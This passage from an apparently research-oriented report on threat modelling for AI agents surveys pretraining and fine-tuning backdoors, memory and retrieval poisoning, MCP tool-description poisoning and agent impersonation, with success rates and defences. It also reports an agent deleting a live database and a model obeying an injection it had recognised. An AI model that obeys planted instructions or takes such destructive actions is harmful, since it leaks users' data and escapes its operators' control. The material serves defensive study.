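| Supply chain and trust-root subversion | An agent relies on illegitimate software or contacts | 13 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
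| State-binding failures | The payment departs from the conditions the user approved | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Accountability failures | Records don't show who was responsible | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 48 | 19 | 13 | 16 |

STRIDE-GPT covered 32 of the 48 threats (67%) at least partly and 19 (40%) fully. It did best on authority spoofing and worst on accountability failures, even though STRIDE has a category, repudiation, that covers missing records.

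The reference list came from the MAESTRO analysis, so MAESTRO scores 100% by construction, and the scores don't show that it finds 50% more threats than STRIDE. The two analyses also involved very different amounts of work. A research team built the list, while STRIDE-GPT made a single pass over each architecture and might have found more threats with more passes. The fairest evidence for the list is that all 124 scenarios matched something in it, so STRIDE-GPT found nothing that the team had overlooked. This is a fairly weak test, because a scenario needed only to support part of a match.

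Using a model as judge adds further uncertainty. The judge, gpt-5.5, came from the same developer as gpt-5.3, which wrote the scenarios, and a model might favor work by other models from its developer. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) avoided this by using a judge from a different model family, and its matches were also checked by hand. The bias may be small, though. *CTIConnect* (2025), a test of how well models handle reports on cyber threats, found that a GPT-4 judge agreed strongly with experts and showed no measurable bias towards its own family.

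A bigger problem is that people checked only some of the verdicts. Aviv and colleagues reviewed the 32 matches and changed one from full to partial, but they didn't review the 16 "no match" verdicts in the same way. Two outside annotators assessed only whether each of those 16 threats was valid and different from the ones already matched. They agreed on 15 and settled the last by discussion. Neither check would reveal a scenario that the judge had wrongly dismissed, so the true coverage could be higher than 67%.

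### Whether raters agree on severity

A single rater had assigned the original severity scores, so Aviv and colleagues asked eight other people from universities and industry to score 25 of the threats. Everyone rated the same five, and each person also rated one of two batches of ten. The raters filled in 11 CVSS items and the ten agent factors for each threat, and the researchers calculated the score. The score fell in the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%).

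Some of that agreement comes from the width of the bands. Medium runs from 4.0 to 6.9, and under version 0.5 a three-point difference in the factor total changes the score by only about 1.5. Raters can therefore disagree on several items and still land in the same band. The team's main statistic, Gwet's AC2, was 0.98 out of 1, but it counts near misses as substantial partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a more conservative measure that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98.

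So different people can probably apply the scoring guide consistently. But the raters received a ready-made list of threats, so the study doesn't show whether they would have found the same ones themselves. It also doesn't show whether threats with high scores do more harm in practice.

### Incomplete reference lists

A coverage figure depends on the list of threats used to calculate it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to agent systems. OWASP's guidance for agents scored highest, but it offered at least moderate help with only 65.3% of the threats. A method could match everything in that guidance and still miss about a third of the 193, which are themselves only one team's list. In *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, language models analysed 24 systems with 745 known threats and also suggested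 plausible threats that weren't on the list, which a coverage score doesn't count.

Coverage also counts easy and difficult threats equally. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with the work of human novices and experts. The tools did particularly badly on the expert-level threats. A tool that finds two-thirds of the threats on a list may be finding only those that a competent team would have thought of anyway.

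One way around these problems is to use flaws that are known to exist. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) took two programs built with deliberate security holes for training. They gave two threat modelling tools the design documents but not the list of holes. Microsoft's tool, which relies on STRIDE, covered 39 of the 70 holes. The team's own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses a language model, covered up to 65. One of the programs, an imitation bank, has an AI customer support feature with 10 known holes, all of which ThreMoLIA found and Microsoft's tool missed.

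ThreMoLIA's best result for the bank combined two analyses with different prompts. Separately they covered 54 and 52 of the bank's 63 flaws, and together 58, which suggests that a single run of STRIDE-GPT may also understate what the tool can find. But this kind of test doesn't penalise a tool for listing irrelevant threats, and people who build training programs tend to choose well-known flaws, while an attacker may exploit less familiar ones.

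The two counts from 2026 don't transfer easily to the email assistant either. The small firm's system follows a fixed sequence of steps, and many of the payment threats concern signatures that the assistant doesn't use.

### The share of real attacks

A firm would most like to know how many of the attacks it will face are in its threat model. To calculate this, researchers would need threat models written before the attacks and a full count of the attacks, including those nobody noticed, but no such count exists for agents.

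*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest thing. It catalogues 487 publicly reported events, but only 110 are attacks or attempted attacks in the wild. Another 285 are research demonstrations or flaws that researchers or companies disclosed. The other 92 are failures with no attacker, which a threat model that considered only attackers would miss. In one of these, a programming agent reportedly deleted a company's live database.

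The registry's contents also depend on who publishes. Among the 336 events in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved real harm. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40%. Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry can't provide failure rates, because it doesn't record how many agents are in use or how similar systems fared.

Successful defences distort the record further. OWASP (2026) compared expert opinion with thousands of real incidents for the new edition of its list. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection, the experts' top choice, wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop it, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Threat modelling would have the same effect. If a team foresees an attack and blocks it, there may be no incident to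 report, so public incidents will over-represent attacks that teams failed to foresee. Checking a method against those incidents could therefore understate how many threats it finds, especially if the method works well.

A method can foresee a threat without stopping it or even finding it in a finished system. Aviv and colleagues also built a scanner that checks software for threats in their catalogue. On their own test system, it found 14 of 18 threats, counting each threat once per architecture. The four it missed all involved semantic manipulation, including context poisoning.

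*The Battle for New York*, by Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, did follow real attacks, though it predates today's agents. In 2017 the researchers taught a threat modelling method to 25 people at the organisation that defends New York City's computer systems. Over the next 120 days, defences the participants designed blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts. The researchers couldn't run a comparison group in a live operation, so the figures don't show how many of those attempts other defences would have stopped. They also don't show how many attacks got through.

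A better study would recruit several hundred firms about to deploy similar agents and randomly assign each firm to either a threat modelling method or the same number of hours of ordinary security review. The firms would submit their findings before deployment, so that nobody could add threats with hindsight, and the agents would then log every input and tool call for a year.

Real attacks alone would probably be too rare. If 2% of firms suffered a serious attack in a year, only about four firms in a group of 200 would be affected. Outside testers who hadn't seen the firms' findings would therefore have to attack the agents too, which would also give the researchers a known total of test attacks. Judges who didn't know which group a firm belonged to would decide whether the firm had described each attack specifically enough to suggest a defence. The researchers could then report the share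 of attacks that each group foresaw and the share that it blocked, and count the irrelevant threats.

An easier option would be to reconstruct the designs of systems in the incident registry as they were before the incidents. Analysts who hadn't heard of the incidents would model the threats, and researchers would check whether they listed what later happened. The result would apply only to incidents that became public. Testing AI tools this way would also be hard, because a model's training data may include reports of the incident. Adamov and colleagues faced the same problem with their two training programs and renamed both before giving them to the model, but a distinctive design could still be recognisable.

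## Data poisoning of training sets, memory and tool descriptions

Data poisoning means planting false or malicious content in data that an agent learns from, stores or consults. The researchers identified it with all three methods they tried at the small firm, but the term covers several attacks that call for different defences. The main routes differ in what the attacker can write to and how long the planted content keeps working.

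| Route | What the attacker writes to | When the agent takes it in | What triggers the harm | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Public web pages | When a developer first trains the model | A phrase or file name in a later prompt | For the life of the model, though further training can weaken it |
| Fine-tuning data | Recordings of agents at work, or the web pages and tools those agents use | When a developer adapts the model to a job | Text like that in the poisoned recordings | For the life of the model |
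| Retrieval store or memory | Documents and emails whose content gets saved | When a later task retrieves the entry | A request on a related subject | Until someone deletes the entry and every copy |
| Tool description | The text a tool server supplies about itself | At the start of a session | The model reading its list of tools | Until the owner removes the tool or the text changes |

On most of these routes, the harm comes well after the attacker plants the data. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) classifies 284 attacks on agents from 98 sources. Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval stores, 31 take effect only when the agent recalls the planted text. Tests run on the day the text is planted may therefore miss the attack.

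Kim and colleagues assume that an outsider can poison a tool's description, but that poisoning a model or a memory is less practical because it requires access to the agent's internals. Later experiments have weakened the second assumption, because the attackers in them only needed to publish web pages or send one email.

### Pretraining data

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the public web. In post-training, they use smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples to teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Attackers who poison training data usually want to create a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input.

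Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an unrealistic amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

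The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the attack, probably because larger models learn more from each example. If the pattern holds for still larger models, poisoning would get easier as training sets grow, because attackers would have more places to publish and wouldn't need more documents.

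This backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, which could disable the email assistant but wouldn't leak a customer's record. It may not be permanent either. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried for something more dangerous. They wanted an agent that types commands into a computer to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. They pretrained models of three sizes on poisoned data, then turned them into agents with clean post-training. They compared two kinds of poisoned document:

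- Demonstrations were fake transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command.
- Declarations were ordinary-looking texts, such as a programmer's note about a routine repair, which stated that the trigger calls for the command.

They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would turn up naturally on Anthropic's computers.

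Declarations with the file-path trigger worked best. When they made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) issued the malicious command for 92.7% of requests that contained such a path, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. With demonstrations, even the largest agent issued it for only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a declaration teaches the model a supposed fact, which clean post-training does nothing to correct, while a demonstration teaches a habit that later examples can overwrite. Declarations are also harder to filter out because they look like ordinary technical writing.

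Hu and colleagues let the agent try each request 32 times, and the 92.7% counts a success for the attacker if any attempt produced the command. The average success rate on a single attempt could be as low as 8%, since 1 − 0.92³² is about 93%. That might still be enough for an attacker whose target uses the agent all day.

The attack also took far more than 250 documents. The team added about 500,000 to reach 0.1% of the data. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent issued the command for only 1.4% of requests, again in 32 attempts. So the 250 figure applies to simple disruption, and an attacker who wants an agent to take a specific action may need many more. The number needed for a leading model is unknown, because all the agents in this study were far smaller and success rose with size.

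Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because without a trigger the agents almost never issued the command and did as well on standard benchmarks as agents trained without poisoned data. Screening the training data would work only if it caught nearly every poisoned document, so Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check the agent's actions before they run, for instance against a list of permitted commands. They didn't measure how well this works.

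The firm with the email assistant rents its model from a cloud provider and can't inspect the training data. Taint labels won't help, since they record where text came from, not what the model learned in training. But the firm can restrict the email tool so that it sends only to the customer whose request the assistant is handling, and that restriction would hold whatever had triggered the model.

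### Recordings of agents at work

Developers often make a cheap agent by fine-tuning a small model (training it further for a particular job) on recordings of a more capable agent. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by the software company ServiceNow, describes three points at which an attacker can get into this process. In direct data poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the recordings. In an attack through a backdoored base model, the attacker publishes the model that the developer fine-tunes. In environment poisoning, the attacker controls only a web page or tool that the capable agent uses while being recorded. Instructions hidden there trick the agent into leaking data, and the small model learns to do the same from the recording.

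The team tested each entry point on a shop's customer service agent and a web-browsing agent. The percentages in the table show how often the fine-tuned agent sent a user's data to the attacker's server when the trigger was present.

| Entry point | Customer service agent | Web agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct data poisoning | 97.1% with 100 poisoned examples (2.5% of the data) | 99.1% with 454 (1%) |
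| Backdoored base model | Over 90% after further training on clean data | 100% after further training on clean data |
| Environment poisoning | 100% with 200 poisoned examples (5%) | 91.7% with 1,242 (2.3%) |

Direct poisoning of the customer service agent took effect suddenly between 80 and 100 poisoned examples. The backdoor never worked with 40 examples, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked almost every time with 100. For the base models, 25% or 50% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, much more than an attacker might manage, so the second row may overstate how well a backdoor planted with less poisoned data would survive.

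In the environment poisoning tests, the trigger was the hidden instruction, so the attack resembles ordinary prompt injection. To separate the two, Boisvert and colleagues gave the same instruction to agents that had not been trained on the poisoned recordings. The customer service agent obeyed it 17% of the time and the web agent 41%. The poisoned training made this existing weakness much worse.

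Task performance didn't reveal the poisoning. The poisoned customer service agent completed about 44% of its tasks, compared with 23% before fine-tuning, so a developer would have seen an improvement. Reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor. In one run, it raised the share of completed tasks from 35% to 45%, while the attack's success rate stayed above 99%. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, and the training tasks never included the trigger, so training didn't discourage the leak.

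The team then tested the defences that a careful developer might use:

- Screening the recordings: four safety filters examined the data before training. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned examples. One of them flagged 52% of the clean customer service data as well, apparently because it objected to any address or card number.
- Screening for hidden instructions: the best filter caught 69% of the environment-poisoned web examples with no false alarms. More than 370 would still have got through. In the tests of direct poisoning, the attack began to work at 225 examples and was almost certain to work at 454.
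- Inspecting the model: a program that looks for unusual changes in a model's weights detected every attack, but it also raised the alarm on 97% of harmless customer service tasks and on all harmless web tasks.
- Filtering while the agent runs: the better of two filters reduced the attack's success rate on the web agent from 92% to 85%. Neither had any effect on the customer service agent.

Most of these filters assess a piece of text or a single action by itself. Sending customer details to a web address may be proper in one task and a leak in another, and a filter can't reliably distinguish the two without information about the task.

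Environment poisoning could reach the email assistant if the firm fine-tuned a cheaper model on the assistant's logs. Any log in which a malicious PDF had fooled the assistant would train the new model to leak data. The firm knows what its assistant is supposed to do, so it could discard every log in which the assistant emailed anyone but the customer concerned. This simple check on actions might work better than the filters, although the study did not test it.

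### Retrieval stores

Many agents look things up in a collection of documents too large to fit in a prompt. The usual method converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages about similar things get similar vectors. The software then converts each request into a vector too and adds the passages with the nearest vectors to the prompt.

A poisoned passage therefore needs a vector close enough to that of the victim's request for the software to select it, and text that then makes the model do what the attacker wants. The simplest way to get a passage selected is to write about the subject of the expected request in the words people would use. For example, a false pricing rule that mentions market reports, discounts and renewals will tend to be selected when a customer asks for a discount on a market report.

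AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, is more precise. The attacker runs an automated search for a short trigger phrase that moves any request containing it into an otherwise empty region of the vector space, close to the planted passages. Requests with the phrase then retrieve the planted passages, while other requests retrieve the normal documents. But the attacker needs both write access to the store and a way to get the phrase into a request.

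Researchers have tested two defences against AgentPoison. One discards text that looks statistically odd, as triggers found by computer search often do. The other rewords each request before the agent searches its store, which may break up the trigger phrase. Truong-Le and colleagues rate both as offering limited protection. Neither is likely to stop the false pricing rule, which is ordinary prose and needs no trigger phrase. Controlling who can add documents to the store is a better defence against that rule.

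### Memory

Control over who can write is harder to achieve for an agent's memory, because the agent writes the entries itself and bases them on whatever it has read. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle with two formulas:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before session t, the agent searches (ρ) the memory left by earlier sessions (Mₜ₋₁) for anything relevant to the new request (xₜ) and adds the results (cₜ) to the prompt. After the session, it updates (U) the memory with a record of the session (τₜ), including the emails and tool results it read. A stranger whose email the agent reads in session 5 can therefore influence the memory M₅, and through it the prompt in any later session.

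MINJA, a 2025 attack, showed that an ordinary user can poison an agent's memory using only queries. It works on agents that share one memory among all their users and save past exchanges as examples to follow. The attacker asks normal-looking questions with added hints that lead the agent to a false line of reasoning, and the agent saves the exchange. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter hints, until the saved examples contain the false reasoning but little trace of the hints. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves one of these examples and copies its reasoning. The email assistant would be exposed to this attack because it keeps its notes from all customers in the same memory.

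Another early attack, Zombie Agents, planted instructions on web pages. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), the attack works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates from memory would defeat it.

Newer attacks are more economical. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, allowed the attacker a single email to a personal assistant with a lasting memory. The attacker couldn't query the assistant or see how it reacted. To count as a success, the email had to pass three tests:

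1. The assistant saved the false memory.
2. Its reply to the user didn't mention this or arouse suspicion.
3. The memory changed its behaviour in a later session.

The team built an imitation of the target and trained a language model to write emails that worked on it. They then sent emails for 56 new cases to real assistant programs through a working mail server. The full attack succeeded in 49 cases (87.5%) against OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, running GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 40 (71.4%) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code tools and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may resist the attack better. The attack still worked against defences that filter the input, strengthen the model or restrict the system around it.

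This test is stricter than most because it requires a discreet reply, but that requirement would be easier to meet with the email assistant. Some agents check the inbox on a schedule and contact the user only when something important comes up. If the firm let its assistant process email overnight, nobody would be reading its messages when it saved the note about the auditor.

Yang and colleagues tracked planted instructions over longer periods. They put one poisoned tool result into each of 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some of them 60 sessions long, and compared five memory systems. All five were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. When a language model rewrote the planted text to suit a particular memory system, the attack's success rate rose by roughly 2% to 31%. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM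 Agents* (2026) similarly tunes one text so that an agent will save, retrieve and obey it.

Poison can last in two ways, which Yang and colleagues measure separately. In persistence, the original entry stays in memory and the agent keeps retrieving it. In propagation, the agent retrieves the entry, acts on it and saves a record of what it did, which becomes a new poisoned entry. Propagation makes the poison harder to remove. Suppose the assistant has sent three reports to the false auditor and made a note each time. If the firm deletes the stranger's original note, the assistant can still infer from the other three that auditors get copies.

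#### Defending a memory

*MemPoison* (2026) finds that checking each entry before the agent saves it works much less well once attacks go beyond plainly false or malicious entries. Some entries do harm only in combination. For example, one note might give an auditor's email address, and another might say that the auditor receives copies of market reports. Each looks reasonable, so a filter that examines them one at a time has no reason to reject either. Other entries do nothing until a particular situation arises.

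Another option is to save fewer memories. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents which readily save and retrieve memories do better on long tasks but are also easier to poison. For the email assistant, the useful notes are probably things like a customer's preferred format, and the account manager could approve these in a weekly list. The assistant could be barred from saving notes about where to send reports and take addresses only from the customer records. It would be somewhat less convenient, but it could no longer save the auditor's note.

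The firm could test such a rule with the procedure from *ZoneClaw* (2026). The agent first does a task that exposes it to the attack. The testers then start a fresh copy of the agent with the saved memory files but no record of the conversation, and give it a second task. Any harm in the second task must come from the saved memory files.

Evidence about repairing a memory after an attack is scarce. Truong-Le and colleagues found 452 safeguards in the literature. More than half are for prevention, while only 14 correct a compromised system and 2 support recovery afterwards. Because copies of poisoned content can spread through a memory, it would help the firm to record which email each note came from and which earlier notes the assistant had read when writing it.

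#### MemoryTrap

Security researchers at Cisco demonstrated a memory attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They named it MemoryTrap, according to OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. It starts when a programmer asks the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted source:

1. The agent offers to install the code packages that the project needs, and the programmer agrees.
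2. One package contains a script that runs automatically during installation, a normal feature of the package system.
3. The script overwrites the agent's memory files for every project on the computer. It also changes a global setting so that the attacker's text accompanies each new request.
4. The script alters the programmer's command-line settings so that the agent's memory turns itself back on if the programmer has switched it off.

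Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these memory files into its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model treats as most authoritative. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to store a secret access key, it recommended putting the key directly in the shared source code, a serious security mistake, and gave no warning. In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, one of the researchers, says that a single poisoned memory can also spread to other users and to the helper agents that an agent starts.

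Anthropic removed users' memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. That gives a poisoned memory less authority, but neither company has published figures on how much less often the agent obeys one. Anthropic also argued that the agent is meant to trust the user's own account, including scripts that run under it, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is a fair point about how the attack starts, since an attacker who can run a script on someone's computer can already do a lot of damage. But this script also leaves bad advice in a text file, in a tone the programmer has learned to trust, whereas most malicious scripts leave behind a program that security software can look for.

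### Tool descriptions

Tool poisoning is data poisoning of the text by which a tool presents itself to the model. In MCP, this text comes from the tool's server, and the protocol sets no limit on the length or content of a description. An attack typically goes as follows:

1. The attacker publishes a tool server that does something useful, or gains control of an existing one, and the victim connects an agent to it.
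2. At the start of a session, the agent program asks the server for its tools and copies the descriptions into the prompt.
3. The model reads an instruction in one of the descriptions, such as a supposed compliance rule about sending files to a logging address.
4. While working on the user's request, the model carries out the instruction with another, legitimate tool.

The attack can work without the model calling the poisoned tool, so it matters even when the supplier already handles sensitive data. The company behind the email assistant's attachment reader, for example, sees customers' PDFs as part of its service but has no access to the customer records. A poisoned description could get the model to fetch those records and pass them along with the next file.

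*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports the broadest test of tool poisoning so far. It sorts the known techniques into 25 classes, according to how the attacker's text gets into the prompt and why it works. In one class, the attacker puts a plain instruction in the tool's description. In others, the attacker hides it in the explanation of a parameter or splits it among several places. In a "rug pull", the server changes a harmless description after the user has approved it.

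The researchers turned 23 of the classes into 45 attack scenarios and ran them on 18 models. They tested each model with 11 agent frameworks, which are code libraries that connect a model to its tools, and with OpenAI's programming interface alone. Of the 9,720 combinations, 9,215 produced a result.

#### Counting real leaks

Earlier studies mostly counted an attack as successful if the model requested the tool call the attacker wanted. One of them, MCPTox, reported success rates of up to 72.8% by this measure. But a requested call may have no effect, so Shaikh and Montaruli let the tools run. They put a secret in a file the agent could read, set up a server to stand in for the attacker's, and checked both the agent's tool calls and the traffic that reached the server.

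| Strongest evidence | Cases | Share of the 9,215 results |
|---|---|---|
| The secret arrived at the attacker's server | 255 | 2.8% |
| A request arrived, but without the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The agent made a call the attacker wanted, but nothing arrived | 1,371 | 14.9% |
| Total | 2,113 | 22.9% |

The headline success rate is 22.9%, but confirmed theft is much rarer, and the true rate of harm probably lies in between. In 1,067 of the cases in the third row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which in the test only recorded the call. A real attacker would own that server and receive any data in the call. In another 290 cases, the agent read the planted file without sending it anywhere.

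#### Models and frameworks

The choice of model mattered most. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 12.4%. Newer models weren't always safer. Anthropic's newest three were all below 2%, compared with 12% to 15% for its older ones, but Mistral Large 3's rate was twice its predecessor's. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only 10 times, but in 4 of those cases it identified the text as a prompt injection and still obeyed it.

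The low figures may understate the risk. The scenarios use published techniques and are the same for every model, so some models' training may have included similar attacks. An attacker who refined new wording on an imitation of the target, as Zhang and colleagues did with their emails, might succeed more often.

None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for malicious content. Attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups, and the other three differed because of incidental features of their design. Pydantic AI (16.6%) does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as program code, and the models seem to have been more likely to follow malicious instructions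 in that form.

Success rates also varied widely by type of attack. Instructions in Chinese or German, framed as a compliance requirement, succeeded 66% of the time, while text hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 attempts.

#### Checking descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that examines tool descriptions when an agent first connects to a server. It looks for commands that mention tools or web addresses, for encoded text and for unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios, all through the search for commands. It also wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they advised the model to use a different tool for some purpose. The other 25 scenarios got past it because the instruction was somewhere else, such as in a tool's results, or was phrased as a policy or in another language.

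The researchers recommend guarding against rug pulls by storing a fingerprint of each tool description and raising an alarm if the description changes. This should catch any later change, but not a description that was malicious from the start. They didn't measure how well it works. Rejecting duplicate tool names, as Pydantic AI does, takes almost no effort and stops a whole group of attacks.

It is unclear who should do the checking. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The developers of LangChain, the most popular of the frameworks, replied that their library is meant to pass descriptions on unchanged. Microsoft replied to a report about a related framework that the attacker must already control a server that Microsoft's documentation describes as trusted. The team behind MCP's development kit thinks the agent program should review tool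 calls.

Microsoft's argument is reasonable for a server that a company runs itself. It is weaker for the attachment reader, because the firm can check the description when it signs up but can't control what the supplier sends later. A simple fix is for the firm's agent program to take only the tool's name and parameters from the server and show the model a description the firm has written itself. A poisoned description would then never reach the model. However, the model would still receive the text extracted from each PDF, and the server could still misuse the files if its code does more than the supplier's description states.

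## Agent impersonation

In agent impersonation, an attacker gets a system to accept one agent, tool server or caller as another. A poisoned tool description, by contrast, comes from a server that the firm chose to use. Impersonation can happen when the email assistant looks for the supplier's agent, when it sends that agent a request, or when the supplier's agent identifies whose request it is answering.

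| Where identity fails | Example with the supplier's agent | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The assistant reads a forged agent card and takes an impostor for the supplier | Every quote request, and a way to put text into the prompt |
| The connection | Another server offers a tool much like the quote tool, and the model picks it | The quote requests that go astray |
| The receiving end | The supplier's agent answers a rival as if it were the firm | The firm's prices and past orders |

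STRIDE would put all of these under spoofing, but they need different defences.

### Finding the wrong agent

The agent card is the assistant's only source of information about the supplier's agent. According to the documentation for the agent framework AG2, anyone who can alter or replace the card can redirect calls to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks.

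To impersonate an agent, an attacker can tamper with its card where the owner publishes it, on its way to the reader or in a cache, according to Aviv and colleagues. Without changing the card, the attacker can also hijack the domain name records so that the supplier's address leads elsewhere, or corrupt a registry, a catalogue in which agents look one another up. Ghumare points out that A2A has no standard registry, so each company has to decide which catalogue to trust.

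In a variant called shadowing, the forged card copies a trusted one and changes only the address for requests. The firm might not notice for a long time, because the impostor could forward each request to the real supplier and return the genuine quotes, keeping a copy of everything. The card's descriptions and example requests also enter the assistant's prompt, so a forged card can deliver a prompt injection before the assistant asks for a quote.

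Agents that support the Agent Payments Protocol list a web address identifying the protocol in their cards. In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, an attacker answers a shopping agent's lookup with a card in which that address differs from the official one by one character. The shopping agent compares the addresses loosely, accepts the card and connects to the attacker's server, which supports only version 0.1 of the protocol. The purchase then goes ahead without the protections against reused authorisations that version 0.2 added. The remedy is to require an exact match and abandon the purchase if there isn't one.

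In one well-known case, an MCP server used the name of Postmark, a company that sends emails for other companies' software. In September 2025, the security firm Koi Security reported that someone unconnected with Postmark had published the server, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public library of code packages. Fifteen versions worked as users expected, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that blind-copied every email to an outside address.

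Users installed exactly what the attacker had published and took the name as evidence of who the author was, so the attacker didn't need to forge a signature or steal a password. If the email assistant had used this package to send its reports, a rule in the agent program that allowed only the customer's address would have approved every message, because the package added the extra recipient afterwards. A fingerprint of the tool's description would also have missed the change, which was in the code. A limit on recipients would have worked only if it was applied after the package had run, such as on a mail server that the firm controlled.

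### Reaching the wrong server

A call can reach the wrong tool even when the firm has connected the assistant to the right servers. MCP tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers may both offer a tool called "search". Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, advises agent programs to tell such tools apart, for instance by prefixing each name with a server identifier.

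The firm should choose that identifier itself, because two servers can report the same name. A glossary by Zuplo warns that these names are unverified and shouldn't influence security decisions. *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026) describes how Codex adopted separate names for each server's tools in April 2026.

Prefixes distinguish tools with identical names, but the model still has to choose between similar tools. Suppose the company behind the attachment reader adds a tool for requesting quotes. The agent program can distinguish it from the firm's own quote tool, but the model may pick it anyway, particularly if its description fits the request better. To prevent this, the firm would have to list the tools it accepts from each server and ignore the rest.

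The server handling a task can also change partway through. Aviv and colleagues include this in their catalogue because the payments protocol would not detect a redirection to a malicious tool server during a purchase. MCP no longer has sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Each request is independent, and any copy of a server can answer it, which makes large services easier to run.

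The change probably weakened security only slightly, since a session number only linked requests together and didn't prove who was answering them. But a firm that wants the same party to answer throughout a task must ensure this itself, for example by checking at each connection that the server still holds the same key.

### Serving the wrong caller

The term "confused deputy" comes from a case Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory so it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. A user told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to separate its own authority from the user's.

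The email assistant becomes a confused deputy when a malicious PDF makes it look up other customers' records. The supplier's agent could also become one if it treats every request arriving through a shared gateway as coming from an established customer, because a rival on the same gateway could then ask for the firm's prices.

A related mistake is to treat knowing an identifier as permission. A2A gives every task an identifier, and Ghumare stresses that knowing it shouldn't be enough to read the task. An agent should also return the same error for a task that doesn't exist and one the caller isn't allowed to see. Otherwise a stranger could find out which identifiers are real by trying many of them.

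MCP servers issue similar identifiers, called handles, for things like shopping baskets. The specification calls a handle "a name, not a capability" and advises servers to check the caller's rights on every call. A server without logins can't do this, so its handles work like passwords. They must be hard to guess, and they must expire.

In another of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, a payments platform lacks such checks. It keeps all its merchants' payment credentials in one store and looks them up by transaction reference, without recording which merchant each belongs to. A small merchant collects references during its own checkouts and resubmits them later. The platform checks only that each reference exists, so it returns a credential belonging to a rival's customer.

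### A competitor on a shared platform

The most instructive of the payments demonstrations combines a wrong server with a wrong caller. A camera store and its largest competitor sell through the same platform. Shopping agents, merchants' agents and the credentials provider, which issues credentials for each payment, all reach their tools through one shared MCP layer. Merchants on the platform can run their own tool servers, and the competitor does.

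1. The competitor registers a tool under a name that matches the platform's official tool for price quotes.
2. The shopping agent looks for the tool by name across all connected servers, so some of its requests go to the competitor.
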